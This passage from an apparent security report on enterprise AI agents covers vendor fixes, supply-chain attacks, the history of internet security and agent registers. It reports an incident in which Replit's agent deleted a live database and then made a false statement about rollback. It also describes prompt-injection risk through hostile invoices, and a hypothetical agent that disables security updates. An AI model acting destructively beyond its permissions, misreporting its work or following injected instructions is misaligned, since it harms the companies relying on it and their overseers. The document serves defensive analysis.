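Much of this story comes from Lemkin's posts, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent's widely quoted statement that it panicked deserves no weight as an explanation, because the model generated it in answer to a question, just as it generated the false statement about the rollback.

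Masad announced an automatic separation between development databases, where the agent works, and production databases, which hold the live data. He also announced better rollback and a mode that lets the agent plan without changing the code. NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem of the incident.

The separation is a good fix because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying instructions. It is also the kind of default that CISA would want a vendor to ship from the start. But it applies only to databases that Replit manages. Customers still have the problem Lemkin had if they give another agent a login to a live database, or if the agent can delete their only backup.

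OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, uses this case to argue that companies shouldn't assign safety and security to separate teams when an agent acts on live data. According to Help Net Security's summary, an attacker who injected a prompt would have exploited the same permissions that made the accident possible, so limiting those permissions deals with both accidents and attacks.

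### Components without a dependable vendor

In all four cases, a company was able and willing to repair the product. A typical agent also contains components from publishers the deployer has never dealt with and sometimes never heard of.

The MCP server postmark-mcp, used for sending email, was the first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use, according to Help Net Security. Its publisher built up trust with fifteen clean versions, then added a single line of code that sent data out. A company could have inspected those fifteen versions thoroughly, found nothing, and installed the next one automatically. Because the publisher was the attacker, users could not rely on a vendor fix. They could only remove the package and work out what data had passed through it.

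LiteLLM is a more worrying example because its publisher was honest. It is a free component that lets a program use models from many vendors through one interface, and many agent frameworks include it. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public index that most Python programmers install packages from.

Accounts of the attack conflict. Help Net Security writes that the backdoor was available for three hours, that there were nearly 47,000 downloads in that time, and that anyone who updated also received an autonomous attack bot called hackerbot-claw. The first-hand reports support only part of this.

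FutureSearch was the first to alert PyPI to the malicious package, after finding it on one of its own machines. Its report, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), describes a program that collected passwords, keys and cloud credentials, sent them to the attackers, and tried to install a backdoor and spread to other servers. The malware stole credentials, as LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also describe, but it was not an autonomous bot.

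The bot, hackerbot-claw, does seem to have played a part a month earlier. According to the security firm Integrity360, the bot stole an access token in late February from the project behind Trivy, a security scanner. On 19 March a group known as TeamPCP used the remaining access to distribute a poisoned version of Trivy. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release process, and the poisoned scanner stole LiteLLM's credential for publishing on PyPI. Akamai also reports that TeamPCP used a token stolen three weeks before, and Datadog Security Labs attributes the LiteLLM attack to the same campaign. Help Net Security's claim that the attack needed no human direction after launch therefore looks wrong, at least for the events of March.

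Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says they were live for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but an alert from NHS Digital says they were quarantined at 13:38, which would make the exposure about three hours. LiteLLM has an interest in the shorter figure, but Willison (2026) reports an analysis of PyPI's download data by Daniel Hnyk that supports it, with 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The shorter time is therefore more likely, and "47,000 downloads in three hours" seems to combine two different accounts. The number of victims is unknown because automated systems may download the same package many times a day.

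A company checking its own systems should still cover a longer period. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 that day, when the deletion was complete, to check for the malicious versions.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives LiteLLM's explanation of how the attackers got in. The steps of its release process shared one environment, so the scanner could read long-lived credentials meant for other steps. LiteLLM also hadn't pinned the scanner to an exact version, so the process picked up the poisoned one. The company has since begun to separate the steps, replace the long-lived credentials with temporary ones, and sign its releases so that users can check where they came from.

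The LiteLLM attack partly supports the case for vendors. Customers who used the company's hosted service or its official ready-packaged version weren't affected. The people at risk had installed the package themselves without pinning its version, or had installed other software that pulled it in unpinned. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which had version rules that allowed the malicious releases. FutureSearch received its copy through an MCP plugin running inside Cursor. It noticed only because a bug in the malware crashed the machine, and future attackers may avoid such bugs.

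PyPI could withdraw the packages quickly, but that didn't make the stolen passwords safe to use again. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as compromised and replace it. Only the users can do this, and they need to know which credentials were there.

These attacks also complicate the usual advice to install updates at once. Updating immediately was safer for Cursor and Codex users, but LiteLLM and postmark-mcp users would have been safer waiting. A reasonable policy is to install fixes for published vulnerabilities quickly and wait some days before installing ordinary releases. Dholakia and Jaff plan a similar delay for the packages that LiteLLM uses.

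### Advisories and release frequency

OWASP's 2026 report on agent security, which Help Net Security summarises, tracks 53 agent projects, of which 28 are coding agents. These five had published the most security advisories:

| Project | What it is | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| n8n | Workflow platform | 57 |
| Claude Code | Anthropic's coding agent | 22 |
| AutoGPT | Agent framework | 15 |
| Dify | Agent framework | 13 |
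| Roo-Code | Coding agent | 11 |

The numbers show that flaws in agent software are routine, and that someone at the organisation deploying it has to read the advisories and act on them. They do not rank products by security, because a project gets more advisories if more people examine it and its publisher reports what they find. A project with no advisories may have attracted no attention.

Seven of the projects release updates daily or more often. The fastest, trycua/cua, averaged one every eight hours, or over a thousand a year. No ordinary company can review that many releases of a single component, let alone retest its agents after each one. The deployer therefore has to take the code largely on trust and should control what it can reach.

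### What vendors disclose about safety

Customers could trust vendors more easily if they had good information about their products, but much of it is not public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, including chat products, browser agents and platforms on which businesses build their own. It records eight items on safety and evaluation for each agent, and 135 of the 240 items (56%) had no public information. The share was highest for business platforms, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products.

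| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Has a system card for the agent itself, rather than just for its model | 4 |
| Discloses no internal safety results | 25 |
| Gives no information on testing by third parties | 23 |
| Documents sandboxing or similar isolation | 9 |
| Documents no guardrails at all | 9 |
| Runs autonomously with no documented way to stop it | 4 |
| Has a bug bounty or a channel for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |

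The lack of cards for the agents themselves matters because a test of the model doesn't cover the rest of the product. Evaluating the model alone would have missed both EchoLeak, which got data out through gaps in a link filter and an image policy, and the Codex flaw, which was in the code that set up the sandbox.

The Index covers only public information up to the end of 2025, and Staufer and colleagues did not test the products themselves. A vendor may have safeguards it hasn't documented publicly, and a large customer may be able to obtain test reports under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* fairly calls safety disclosure "dangerously lagging", but poor disclosure doesn't show how safe the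 agents are.

Claude Code was the only product for which the Index found information on all eight safety items, and it has the second-highest number of advisories in OWASP's count. A buyer who avoided products with many advisories would have ruled out the best-documented agent in the Index.

Business platforms tend to offer certificates instead of evaluations. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building agents that work on customer records, has several compliance certifications. HubSpot also mentions a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, but the Index found no published method or results. Compliance certificates are useful, but they mostly cover how the vendor runs its own systems, so the manufacturing company can't use them to predict what its agent will do when it reads a hostile invoice.

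These platforms also leave many safeguards to the customer. For seven of the 13 business products, vendors described guardrails that customers could set up but did not describe any sandboxing or containment. Staufer and colleagues call the resulting agent a joint product of the platform and the business using it, and say that neither can properly see what the other contributed.

Nearly all 30 agents rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. This strengthens the argument for fixing problems in the models themselves, since one improvement reaches many products. But a model version that is worse at resisting attacks reaches them just as fast, and a company that buys agents from three suppliers may find that all three run on the same model.

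### Incentives and contract terms

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that security often fails because the party able to prevent a loss isn't the one that pays for it. In one of his examples, cash machine fraud, American banks generally had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. The American banks spent less on security than the European ones but had much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

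Agent vendors are in a position closer to that of the British banks. If the invoice agent sends $42,000 to a criminal, the manufacturing company bears the loss and the vendor at worst loses a customer. Most vendors surely don't want their customers robbed, but a vendor that chooses a more impressive feature over a safer default gets most of the benefit and bears little of any resulting loss.

Anderson also compared the market for secure software to the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good product from a bad one won't pay extra for the good one, so sellers have little reason to make it. The Index suggests that buyers of agents are in roughly this position. Anderson also argued that vendors have good reason to ship early and deal with security later, because the first company to win a software market often keeps it. The pace of releases in OWASP's report fits this argument, although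 frequent releases also get fixes to customers sooner.

The theory predicts that vendors will do better where buyers can compare results, and this seems to be happening. Anthropic and OpenAI publish the success rates of prompt injection attacks with each major model, others compare them, and the rates have fallen sharply. Nobody publishes comparable figures for the default permissions of business platforms, so a vendor gains little by improving those defaults.

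Contracts mostly don't make vendors pay for losses, though doing so could correct the incentives. Standard terms for business software typically cap the vendor's total liability at the fees paid over a period, often the previous twelve months, and exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. They also tend to make the customer responsible for whatever is done through its accounts, which includes an agent's actions. Terms differ between vendors and change often, so a company has to check its own contracts.

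Suppose the invoice agent costs $1,500 a month and the contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees. The company could then recover at most $18,000 of the $42,000 payment, and only by showing that the vendor had broken the contract. It might be able to show this if a login flaw in the vendor's code had let an intruder in. But if the model followed instructions in an email while every program worked as documented, it is hard to see what the vendor would have breached, especially when the documentation warns that such attacks can succeed.

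Lemkin was promised a refund for the product, which is roughly what a customer on standard terms should expect. A large company may be able to negotiate a higher cap for security failures, or a right to see test results before it signs. A firm of thirty people has the best reasons to rely on its vendor, but it will usually have to accept the standard terms.

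## What early internet security shows about vendors and customers

Under standard terms, the manufacturing company bears most of the loss if its invoice agent pays a criminal. Companies that connected to the internet in the 1990s were in a similar position with their software. Over about twenty years, vendors took over much of the security work, usually after an embarrassing failure, but customers still have to do the rest.

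### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 a program began copying itself across the internet, then a research network of about 60,000 computers. It became known as the Morris worm, after its author. A worm spreads from machine to machine without anyone having to open a file. This one destroyed nothing, but its copies used up so much processing time that many computers became unusable.

The usual estimate that the worm infected 6,000 computers is poorly supported. According to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, the figure reportedly came from someone taking an estimate that 10% of MIT's machines were infected and applying it to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users at other sites put the number at 1,000 to 3,000. GAO's later testimony to Congress, *Information Security* (Dacey, 2003), still gives the 10% figure as fact.

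In 1988 security was almost entirely the customer's job, because the internet's early developers thought each site could best judge what it needed. But the person in charge of a site's computers was often a researcher doing the job part-time, and some sites didn't know who their system managers were. The Morris worm got in that year partly through weak passwords, which the sites could have prevented, and partly through two flaws in widely used software, which most sites could not fix without the vendor.

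The University of California, Berkeley, which distributed one version of the software, posted fixes for both flaws within two days. More than a month later, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied fixes. One large vendor told GAO that a single fix required about 12 patches for its various machines. It also said that it didn't know who some of its customers were, and that sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars.

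That winter, intruders used another known flaw to break into computers at several sites, including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Mitre Corporation. Livermore was still waiting for a patch from one of its vendors. Mitre had installed the patch on many of its computers, but not on the one the intruders broke into.

The US Defense Department's research agency responded to the worm by founding the Computer Emergency Response Team, later the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University in mid-November 1988. It started with five people and a list of over 100 specialists to call. Sites could report attacks to it and learn about fixes, but it had no authority over anyone, so vendors still decided when to write patches and customers decided when to install them.

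### Firewalls and the first CISO

In the early 1990s companies began to put firewalls between their networks and the internet. A firewall passes or blocks traffic according to rules the customer sets, so it can protect a computer with a flaw the vendor hasn't fixed, or that nobody has found yet. But it can't block traffic the business needs, so a company with a public web server has to let web requests in, including hostile ones.

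Citicorp did more because of a theft in 1994, when hackers broke into the system its corporate customers used to move money. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported, from court papers, about 40 transfers totalling more than $10 million between June and October. The bank lost only about $400,000, according to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*, but the case was going to become public, and the board told the chief executive to hire a senior security executive.

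In 1995, Steve Katz became a chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for an organisation's security. He is widely known as the first CISO, though the claim in ISC2's *First CISO Steve Katz Passes Away* (2023) rests on his own account of what a recruiter told him.

Katz built a team of around 600 full-time and part-time staff. He gave them questions about the bank's business rather than its software: whether it wanted to control what people could do and how much they could spend or trade, whether it needed receipts, and how quickly it wanted to hear about a problem. No software vendor could have answered these questions for Citicorp. The same questions would suit an AI agent that handles invoices.

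Katz also visited the bank's 20 biggest customers to explain what had happened, and suggested they ask their other banks about security. Several told him that those banks refused to discuss it. Citicorp reportedly lost no customers over the theft. Much of this is Katz's account of his own success, but it is clear enough that the bank appointed him and paid for a security programme because it stood to lose money and reputation.

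### Code Red, Nimda and the Gates memo

By 2001 the internet was big enough for worms to do serious commercial damage. On 19 July that year, Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that customers had known about for roughly a month. Firewalls were little help against an attack on public web servers.

Nimda followed in September. Dacey writes that a patch had been public since the month before. In a press report reposted by the mailing list Information Security News, a Qualys executive said the vulnerability had been announced four months before the attack. The two may mean different flaws, since Nimda spread in several ways, but in either case customers had been warned.

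In January 2002 Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo called "Trustworthy Computing", in which he told them to put fixing security problems ahead of adding features whenever they had to choose. Microsoft stopped much of its work on Windows for about two months to train its programmers and review code. But the new policy could improve only software that Microsoft had yet to write or revise, and customers were still running products from before 2002, including the database program SQL Server 2000.

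### SQL Slammer

The Slammer worm, which attacked SQL Server in January 2003, is the best test of relying on vendor fixes, because the fix had been available for six months. *Slammer* (Panko, 2003) gives most of these dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 July 2002 | A security firm reports the flaw to Microsoft |
| 24 July 2002 | Microsoft releases a patch and rates it critical |
| August 2002 | David Litchfield, of the same firm, presents working attack code at a security conference |
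| October 2002 | Microsoft releases a combined patch, which undoes the July protection unless the installer picks a certain option |
| 17 January 2003 | Microsoft releases Service Pack 3, which includes the fix and is much easier to install |
| 25 January 2003 | Slammer begins to spread, slightly before 05:30 UTC |

A week from report to patch is fast, but installing the patch was slow because administrators needed an earlier service pack first and then had to make many changes by hand. They also had good reasons to distrust patches. One that Microsoft released for Windows NT in December 2002 could crash the computer, and Microsoft didn't withdraw it until February. Frank Beier, who ran a web design firm, said that in most cases he was better off "playing Russian roulette with the hackers". Anyone who waited for the easier service pack had eight days to test it.

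Many customers didn't know they had the software because other products, including at least two security programs, installed a smaller version of SQL Server called MSDE. Russ Cooper of the security firm TruSecure found that half of the 4,000 computers on his corporate network were vulnerable. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had patched all its servers in July 2002, but infected desktop computers still clogged its network.

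Slammer was tiny. The whole worm fitted into one packet of data, and an infected computer didn't have to wait for a reply before sending the next, so it sent copies as fast as its connection allowed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. Starting from one computer, the number infected after t seconds is then roughly

N(t) = 2^(t / 8.5)

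The formula gives 75,000 infected computers in under two and a half minutes, but it is too simple, because a worm slows down as it runs out of new victims and as its own traffic fills the network. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that Slammer reached its full rate of 55 million probes a second after about three minutes. At that rate, it sent about 4.3 billion probes, one for every internet address, every 80 seconds or so. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers, at least 75,000 machines, whereas Code Red had taken 37 minutes to double its number of infections once.

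People reacted quickly by normal standards, and many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved their networks, but Moore and colleagues point out that it did nothing to limit the spread, which was already almost complete. The FBI's warning centre published its first advisory after 13 hours. The worm carried no destructive code, yet most of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines went out of service and emergency dispatchers outside Seattle had to work on paper. Dacey adds that it disrupted two important systems at a nuclear power plant.

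Critics at the time blamed the customers. Verton (2003) reported that customers could have found the vulnerability with a free tool and closed it with the patch. One administrator said his firm had updated every server within 72 hours of the patch's release. Panko concludes that leaving a critical patch off an important database server was professionally unacceptable, although he also describes Microsoft's patching process as broken.

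He is right on both points, but the second matters more for anyone deciding how far to rely on fixes. Slammer also infected computers at Microsoft. If Microsoft couldn't install its own patch on all its machines in 185 days, a hospital or a web design firm was unlikely to do so reliably.

It's also possible that most customers avoided infection. Microsoft had sold more than a million copies of SQL Server, so 75,000 infected computers might be less than a tenth of those in use, though the true number of infections was higher and nobody knows how many copies were running. Even so, the infected computers caused enough congestion to disrupt the internet for everyone, including customers who had avoided infection by patching everything.

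A firewall rule could have protected many of the unpatched servers from the Slammer worm. Slammer arrived on a network port (a numbered entry point for traffic) that few strangers had any legitimate reason to use, so customers could have blocked the port in advance without knowing about the flaw. The rule wouldn't have stopped a worm that was already inside the network, for instance on an employee's laptop, so customers still needed the patch. Bruce Schneier, who ran a monitoring company and so had a commercial interest, argued that customers should add active monitoring because nobody could keep up with some 20 new patches a week.

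### Monthly patches and safer defaults

Customers had less time to prepare for the next big worm. Researchers told Microsoft about a flaw in Windows on 28 June 2003, and Microsoft released a patch on 16 July. Attack code appeared nine days later, and the Blaster worm began to spread on 11 August. Dacey reports more than 120,000 infected computers in the first 36 hours, but Pethia (2003), in *Testimony of Richard D. Pethia Director, CERT® Coordination Center*, gives 336,000 in 24 hours.

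Blaster also provides some evidence that customers' programmes worked. On 28 July the US government asked its agencies to report whether they had installed the patch. Many said they had patched all their systems, and they reported few Blaster infections. These results were self-reported, and a second worm using the same flaw still affected parts of the Defense and Veterans Affairs departments. Still, naming the flaw, setting a deadline and asking agencies to report back seems to have been more effective than a public advisory alone.

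In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing most of its patches on a fixed day each month. Until then, a patch could come out on any day of the week, and an administrator might have to stop other work to deal with it. A fixed date let companies book staff and test machines in advance, though they sometimes had to wait longer for a fix that was ready. Microsoft still wrote the patches and customers still tested and installed them, but Microsoft now scheduled its releases around its customers' work.

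Pethia, who ran CERT/CC, told Congress in November 2003 that it could take months or years to get a patch onto 90–95% of vulnerable computers, and that there were far too few skilled administrators. Vendors often shipped products with security features switched off, which made them easier to start using and reduced calls to the help desk. He called a "user beware" approach unacceptable and asked vendors for products that were secure out of the box.

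Windows XP had included a firewall since 2001, but it was off by default. Service Pack 2, released in August 2004, turned it on and pressed users to accept automatic updates. The firewall blocked the port through which the Blaster worm had spread, so millions of people who had never heard of the port were now protected from similar attacks.

Even so, from late 2008 the Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched that October. Some owners hadn't installed the patch, and the worm also spread in other ways, including through USB sticks and weak passwords. Vendors had reduced the security work left to customers, mainly for home users, but a company with its own network still had to do most of it.

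### What reduced SQL injection

Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) credits the first documented SQL injection exploit to the researcher Jeff Forristal, in 1998. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of compromises led to better defaults that have made the flaw rare in websites.

He gives no data for the peak or the decline. Malwarebytes points out that people still find SQL injection flaws after 27 years, and some have been very damaging. In 2023 criminals used one in MOVEit, a file transfer product, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. Calling these flaws "rare" may be fair for new websites, but it understates how common they are in business software as a whole.

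The technical fix, the parameterised query, is older than Forristal's article. Java's standard database interface offered it in 1997. Programmers therefore had a complete remedy for at least twelve years while the attacks kept growing, which raises the question of what finally got them to use it.

A web framework is a base on which programmers build a site. Ruby on Rails (2004) and Django (2005) generate most database queries themselves and keep the visitor's text separate from the database commands. Writing a vulnerable query takes extra effort, so even programmers who have never heard of SQL injection are usually safe from it. PHP, the most popular language for websites, changed more slowly. It gained a database interface with parameterised queries in 2004 but didn't remove the old one, which lacked them, until 2015.

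California's breach-notification law took effect in July 2003 and required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their unencrypted personal data. Most other US states followed. From December 2004, the card companies' joint security standard, PCI DSS, required businesses that handled card payments to protect their web applications against injection, among other things. These rules made breaches more expensive and strengthened the case for spending money on fixing old code. But neither rule guaranteed good code. Heartland Payment Systems passed a card-industry assessment in 2008, the same year that criminals who had broken in through SQL injection began stealing its card data. Prosecutors said that more than 130 million card numbers were stolen from Heartland and other victims in the case.

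In their own security programmes, customers tested their sites, searched old code for unsafe queries and bought filters to put in front of applications they couldn't change quickly. This work mattered most for existing software, which a new framework doesn't protect. But it depended on each company finding every weak query on its own.

The frameworks and the rules arrived within a few years of each other, both well before 2010, so the way they work is better evidence than their dates for which of these did most. Notification laws and card rules gave companies a reason to act, but only the frameworks removed the flaw without each programmer having to know about it, so they probably account for most of the improvement in new websites. For older sites, a company's own programme was often the only thing that could help, and the rules probably explain why many companies paid for one.

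### Does the comparison hold for agents?

David C uses this history to warn that a similar wave of breaches may follow if developers build applications without planning for prompt injection. Malwarebytes, which sells security software, passes the warning on to ordinary users and advises them not to let agents handle large transactions or delete files.

The TechRadar guest article *AI agents are inside the enterprise* draws a less convincing lesson, arguing that breaches in the 1990s and 2000s persisted until organisations adopted hardware protection, and that agents now need the same. But frameworks were software, and so were the firewall and update settings in Windows XP. Hardware protection can keep an intruder from tampering with a machine or its keys, but it can't detect that the invoice agent's properly authorised payment is going to the wrong account.

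Still, the early internet and today's AI agents have similar security problems. The number of computers on the internet grew from about 200 in 1982 to more than 60,000 in early 1989, and security was an afterthought for much of that time. Large companies are now adopting agents at a roughly similar pace, though from a higher starting point. Both technologies have had products that lacked basic safeguards. MSDE didn't require a password, and Replit's agent could delete a live database. In 1988 part-time researchers ran the computers, and today, David C writes, even experienced web developers don't understand prompt injection well. The LiteLLM attack reached companies through a component they hadn't chosen, much as Slammer did through MSDE.

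The comparison is weakest for fixes. Keeping patches up to date was demanding, but CERT/CC estimated in 2003 that customers who did so could avoid about 95% of network intrusions. Deployers have no comparable protection against prompt injection, because there is no known equivalent of the parameterised query for frameworks to apply by default. Persuasion alone would therefore achieve much less today than in 1998, when parameterised queries already existed as a remedy for SQL injection and programmers had to be persuaded to use them.

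Agent software also contains ordinary flaws, such as the ones in Cursor and Codex CLI. For these flaws, the old pattern should hold quite well, and customers can reasonably expect vendors to improve their defaults, as Microsoft did. Using the history of one kind of flaw to predict the other would be a mistake.

Attacks on agents differ from Slammer more in how hard they are to block than in their speed. Commentators often emphasise machine speed, which is a problem but not a new one, since Slammer had spread before people could organise a response. Slammer's traffic was easy to recognise and used a port that companies could close without losing much. Moore and colleagues warn that if it had used the port for web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm. The invoice agent has this problem because attacks and invoices both arrive by email, so blocking email would also stop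 the invoices.

Hosted products are the one clear improvement for customers since 2003. If every copy of SQL Server had run on Microsoft's own servers, Microsoft could have fixed them all in July 2002, and there would have been no Slammer. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in roughly this way. The drawback is that users of a hosted agent often can't test a patch before it is installed, as administrators could in 2003.

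Outside pressure is also weaker. Breach-notification laws cover personal data, so a company would probably have to report that an agent had leaked its customers' records. These laws don't generally cover an agent that pays $42,000 to a criminal, and a loss that nobody has to disclose puts little pressure on the vendor or other customers.

SQL injection took about twelve years to go from its first description to its peak. Prompt injection was named in 2022, so the same interval would end in 2034. That is a weak forecast, because it rests on one earlier case and agents are spreading faster than websites with databases did. But the manufacturing company will have to decide what its invoice agent may do long before 2034. Its position on prompt injection is roughly that of a SQL Server administrator in early July 2002, who had no patch to install but could still find the servers and close the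 port.

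## Finding agents, naming owners and deciding what they may do

No single scan finds every AI agent, because agents have no common form. In 2002, by contrast, an administrator could find vulnerable copies of SQL Server by scanning the network with a free tool. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, reports in *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) that an agent can arrive as a plugin, a quick internal script, a workflow built without code, or a new feature in software the company already had. The manufacturing company knows about its invoice agent because it decided to have one, but it may well have others that nobody decided on.

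### Where to look

An agent needs access to every system it uses, so identity and access records are the best place to start looking. An administrator can list the accounts that belong to programs rather than people, the keys that programs use to call other services, and the permissions that employees have granted to outside apps. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites estimates that such machine identities outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1, which would mean over 40,000 in a company of 500 people. Most of them belong to ordinary software. The records also miss agents that work through an employee's own login. Roval AI's *Shadow agents* gives the example of a user whose access looks normal while an agent uses that person's permissions 200 times an hour.

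Network logs show which computers contact the model vendors' servers, and card statements and expense claims show who pays for subscriptions. These records don't distinguish an employee chatting with a model from an agent that sends emails. An agent that comes free with a hosted product doesn't appear in them, because the product's supplier calls the model from its own servers. Nor does an employee's use of a personal account at home.

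A software inventory lists the programs on company machines. It should find Cursor or Codex CLI, and an administrator can extend it to the settings files where coding agents record their MCP servers. But it misses anything hosted elsewhere. It may also show that a program is installed but not that someone has since switched on its agent features.

Asking staff takes little effort and is usually the quickest way to learn what an agent is for. Someone who has built a shortcut for copying orders into a spreadsheet may not think of it as an agent, so "What do you have that runs without you?" is probably a better question than "Do you use AI agents?" People will keep quiet about anything they expect to get into trouble for, so the company should promise not to punish them for what they report.

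Each method has different gaps, so the company should compare the results. An account that no employee recognises is worth investigating, as is an agent that an employee describes but that appears in no log.

### How common shadow agents are

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the past year, 82% had discovered at least one agent they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. The 82% figure is the most widely quoted on this subject. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

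The survey can't confirm the press release's claim that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents". A discovered agent is no longer unknown. The companies that search hardest will also discover the most, and some of the other 18% may not have looked.

The survey also found that 68% of respondents were highly confident in their visibility into agents. If both percentages cover all respondents, at least half were confident and had also found an unknown agent during the year. The Alliance considers this confidence misplaced, which is plausible, although a team that has just found and dealt with an unknown agent has some reason to feel more confident than before. The survey's incident figures look less reliable. It reports that 65% had an agent-related incident in the past year and that all of them suffered material business impact. Most other security incidents are minor, so respondents probably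 counted only the incidents that caused harm.

Other surveys have similar problems. *Shadow AI Agents* (Bowling, 2026) reports a survey by the security company Nokod in which 200 CISOs said their teams could track 44% of the AI apps, agents and automations that business users had built. It's hard to see how the CISOs could know that share without knowing the total. Shadow AI Watch reports a finding from Gravitee, another vendor, that 47% of deployed agents are not actively monitored or secured. Gravitee surveyed 750 executives and 919 technical staff at companies already aware of AI, so Shadow AI Watch treats the result as only a rough indication.

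These surveys make it likely that a company with many agents has some it doesn't know about, but they don't show how many. The Alliance's breakdown by location is more useful, because a company with little time could search the most common places first. In its survey, 51% had found unexpected agents in internal automation or scripting, 47% on language-model platforms, 40% in hosted business software with built-in automation, and 40% in workflows created by developers.

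### Bans without an alternative

Banning agents altogether is unlikely to spare a company the search for them, because staff will still have reasons to use them. A salesperson who saves five hours a week with an agent will be tempted to carry on with a personal account, where the company has no logs and no contract with the vendor. A ban also makes asking staff about agents less useful, since few will admit to breaking it.

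Roval AI cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This suggests that bans don't stop everyone, but it is weak evidence about agents because the survey covered generative AI in general and counted suspicions as well as evidence. It also didn't compare companies that offered an approved alternative with those that didn't, so the argument for offering one rests mainly on common sense.

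The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies not to shut down experimentation, because useful agents come from the same places as shadow agents. Creating an agent should instead trigger a review of its owner, purpose and permissions. The review has to be quick, or employees will evade it as they would a ban. Narrow bans still make sense. For example, the manufacturing company can reasonably forbid unregistered agents from accessing the bank account, especially since it can enforce the rule through the bank login.

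### What to record about each agent

A register of agents is useful if someone can read an entry at three in the morning and know what to switch off. This is what the entry for the invoice agent might look like:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay supplier invoices that match an open order, and pass all others to the accounts team |
| Owner | The head of accounts, by name, with a named deputy |
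| Model and version | Claude Opus 5, in version 4.2 of the agent product, last tested on 14 September 2026 |
| Tools | Read and send email, look up the ledger, make payments |
| Credentials | Its own logins for the mailbox, ledger and bank, which no person or other agent uses |
| Data | Orders, prices, suppliers' bank details, everything in the accounts mailbox |
| Content sources | Emails and attachments from anyone who has the address, and ledger records |
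| Who can stop it | The accounts team in office hours and the IT duty engineer at other times, by disabling the bank login |
| Next review | 1 December 2026, or on any change to the lines above |

An ordinary software inventory would not list an agent's content sources. Listing them here alongside its tools shows that anyone with the email address can try to trigger a payment. The company may not have noticed this when it approved the mailbox and the bank login separately.

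An agent's owner should be someone who runs the business process and has the authority to suspend it. For an agent that pays suppliers, that could be the head of accounts, who knows what a normal payment looks like and will have to explain a wrong one. An IT engineer can keep the software running but can't decide whether the company may pay its suppliers two days late while someone investigates.

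The review date is there because agents tend to stay active after they are no longer needed. Only 21% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance survey had a formal process for retiring them. An agent that nobody retires keeps its logins, and its owner may have left the company.

A register also goes out of date unless something depends on it. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies recommends periodically comparing the register with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it. An unregistered agent then stops working, so its user has a strong incentive to report it. The comparison won't catch an agent using an employee's login. The company should warn staff before it starts denying access, since an unregistered agent may be doing something important.

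### The six agencies' advice

The six agencies come from the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. Their guidance sorts the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, like the hypothetical procurement agent that let an attacker approve payments.
- Design and configuration risks come from poor setup. A support agent might check its permissions once at start-up and continue to rely on them after they should have ended.
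- Behaviour risks include an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, as when one agent invents a fact and the next one acts on it.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a wrong payment and the scattered logs don't show which of them caused it.

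The categories overlap and the agencies don't rank them, but buyers can use them as a checklist. A buyer who asks only about attackers would miss the risk of an agent disabling updates.

The agencies advise companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, starting with clearly defined ones, and to expand an agent's access and autonomy in stages. A company should be equally ready to reduce both when something fails. Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies want organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

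The guidance never defines "low-risk". It also gives a lot of advice on high-impact actions, such as requiring a person to approve them, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. The most sensible reading is probably that the risk depends on what the agent can do alone. An agent that prepares a payment for someone to release is much less dangerous than one that sends the money. On a stricter reading, the invoice agent shouldn't have access to the bank account at all.

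Putting reversibility before efficiency takes staff time. If the manufacturing company receives 400 invoices a month and a person spends two minutes checking each payment, the checks take over 13 hours a month. The company gives up some of the efficiency it hoped to gain from the agent in return for a chance to stop a $42,000 mistake before the money leaves.

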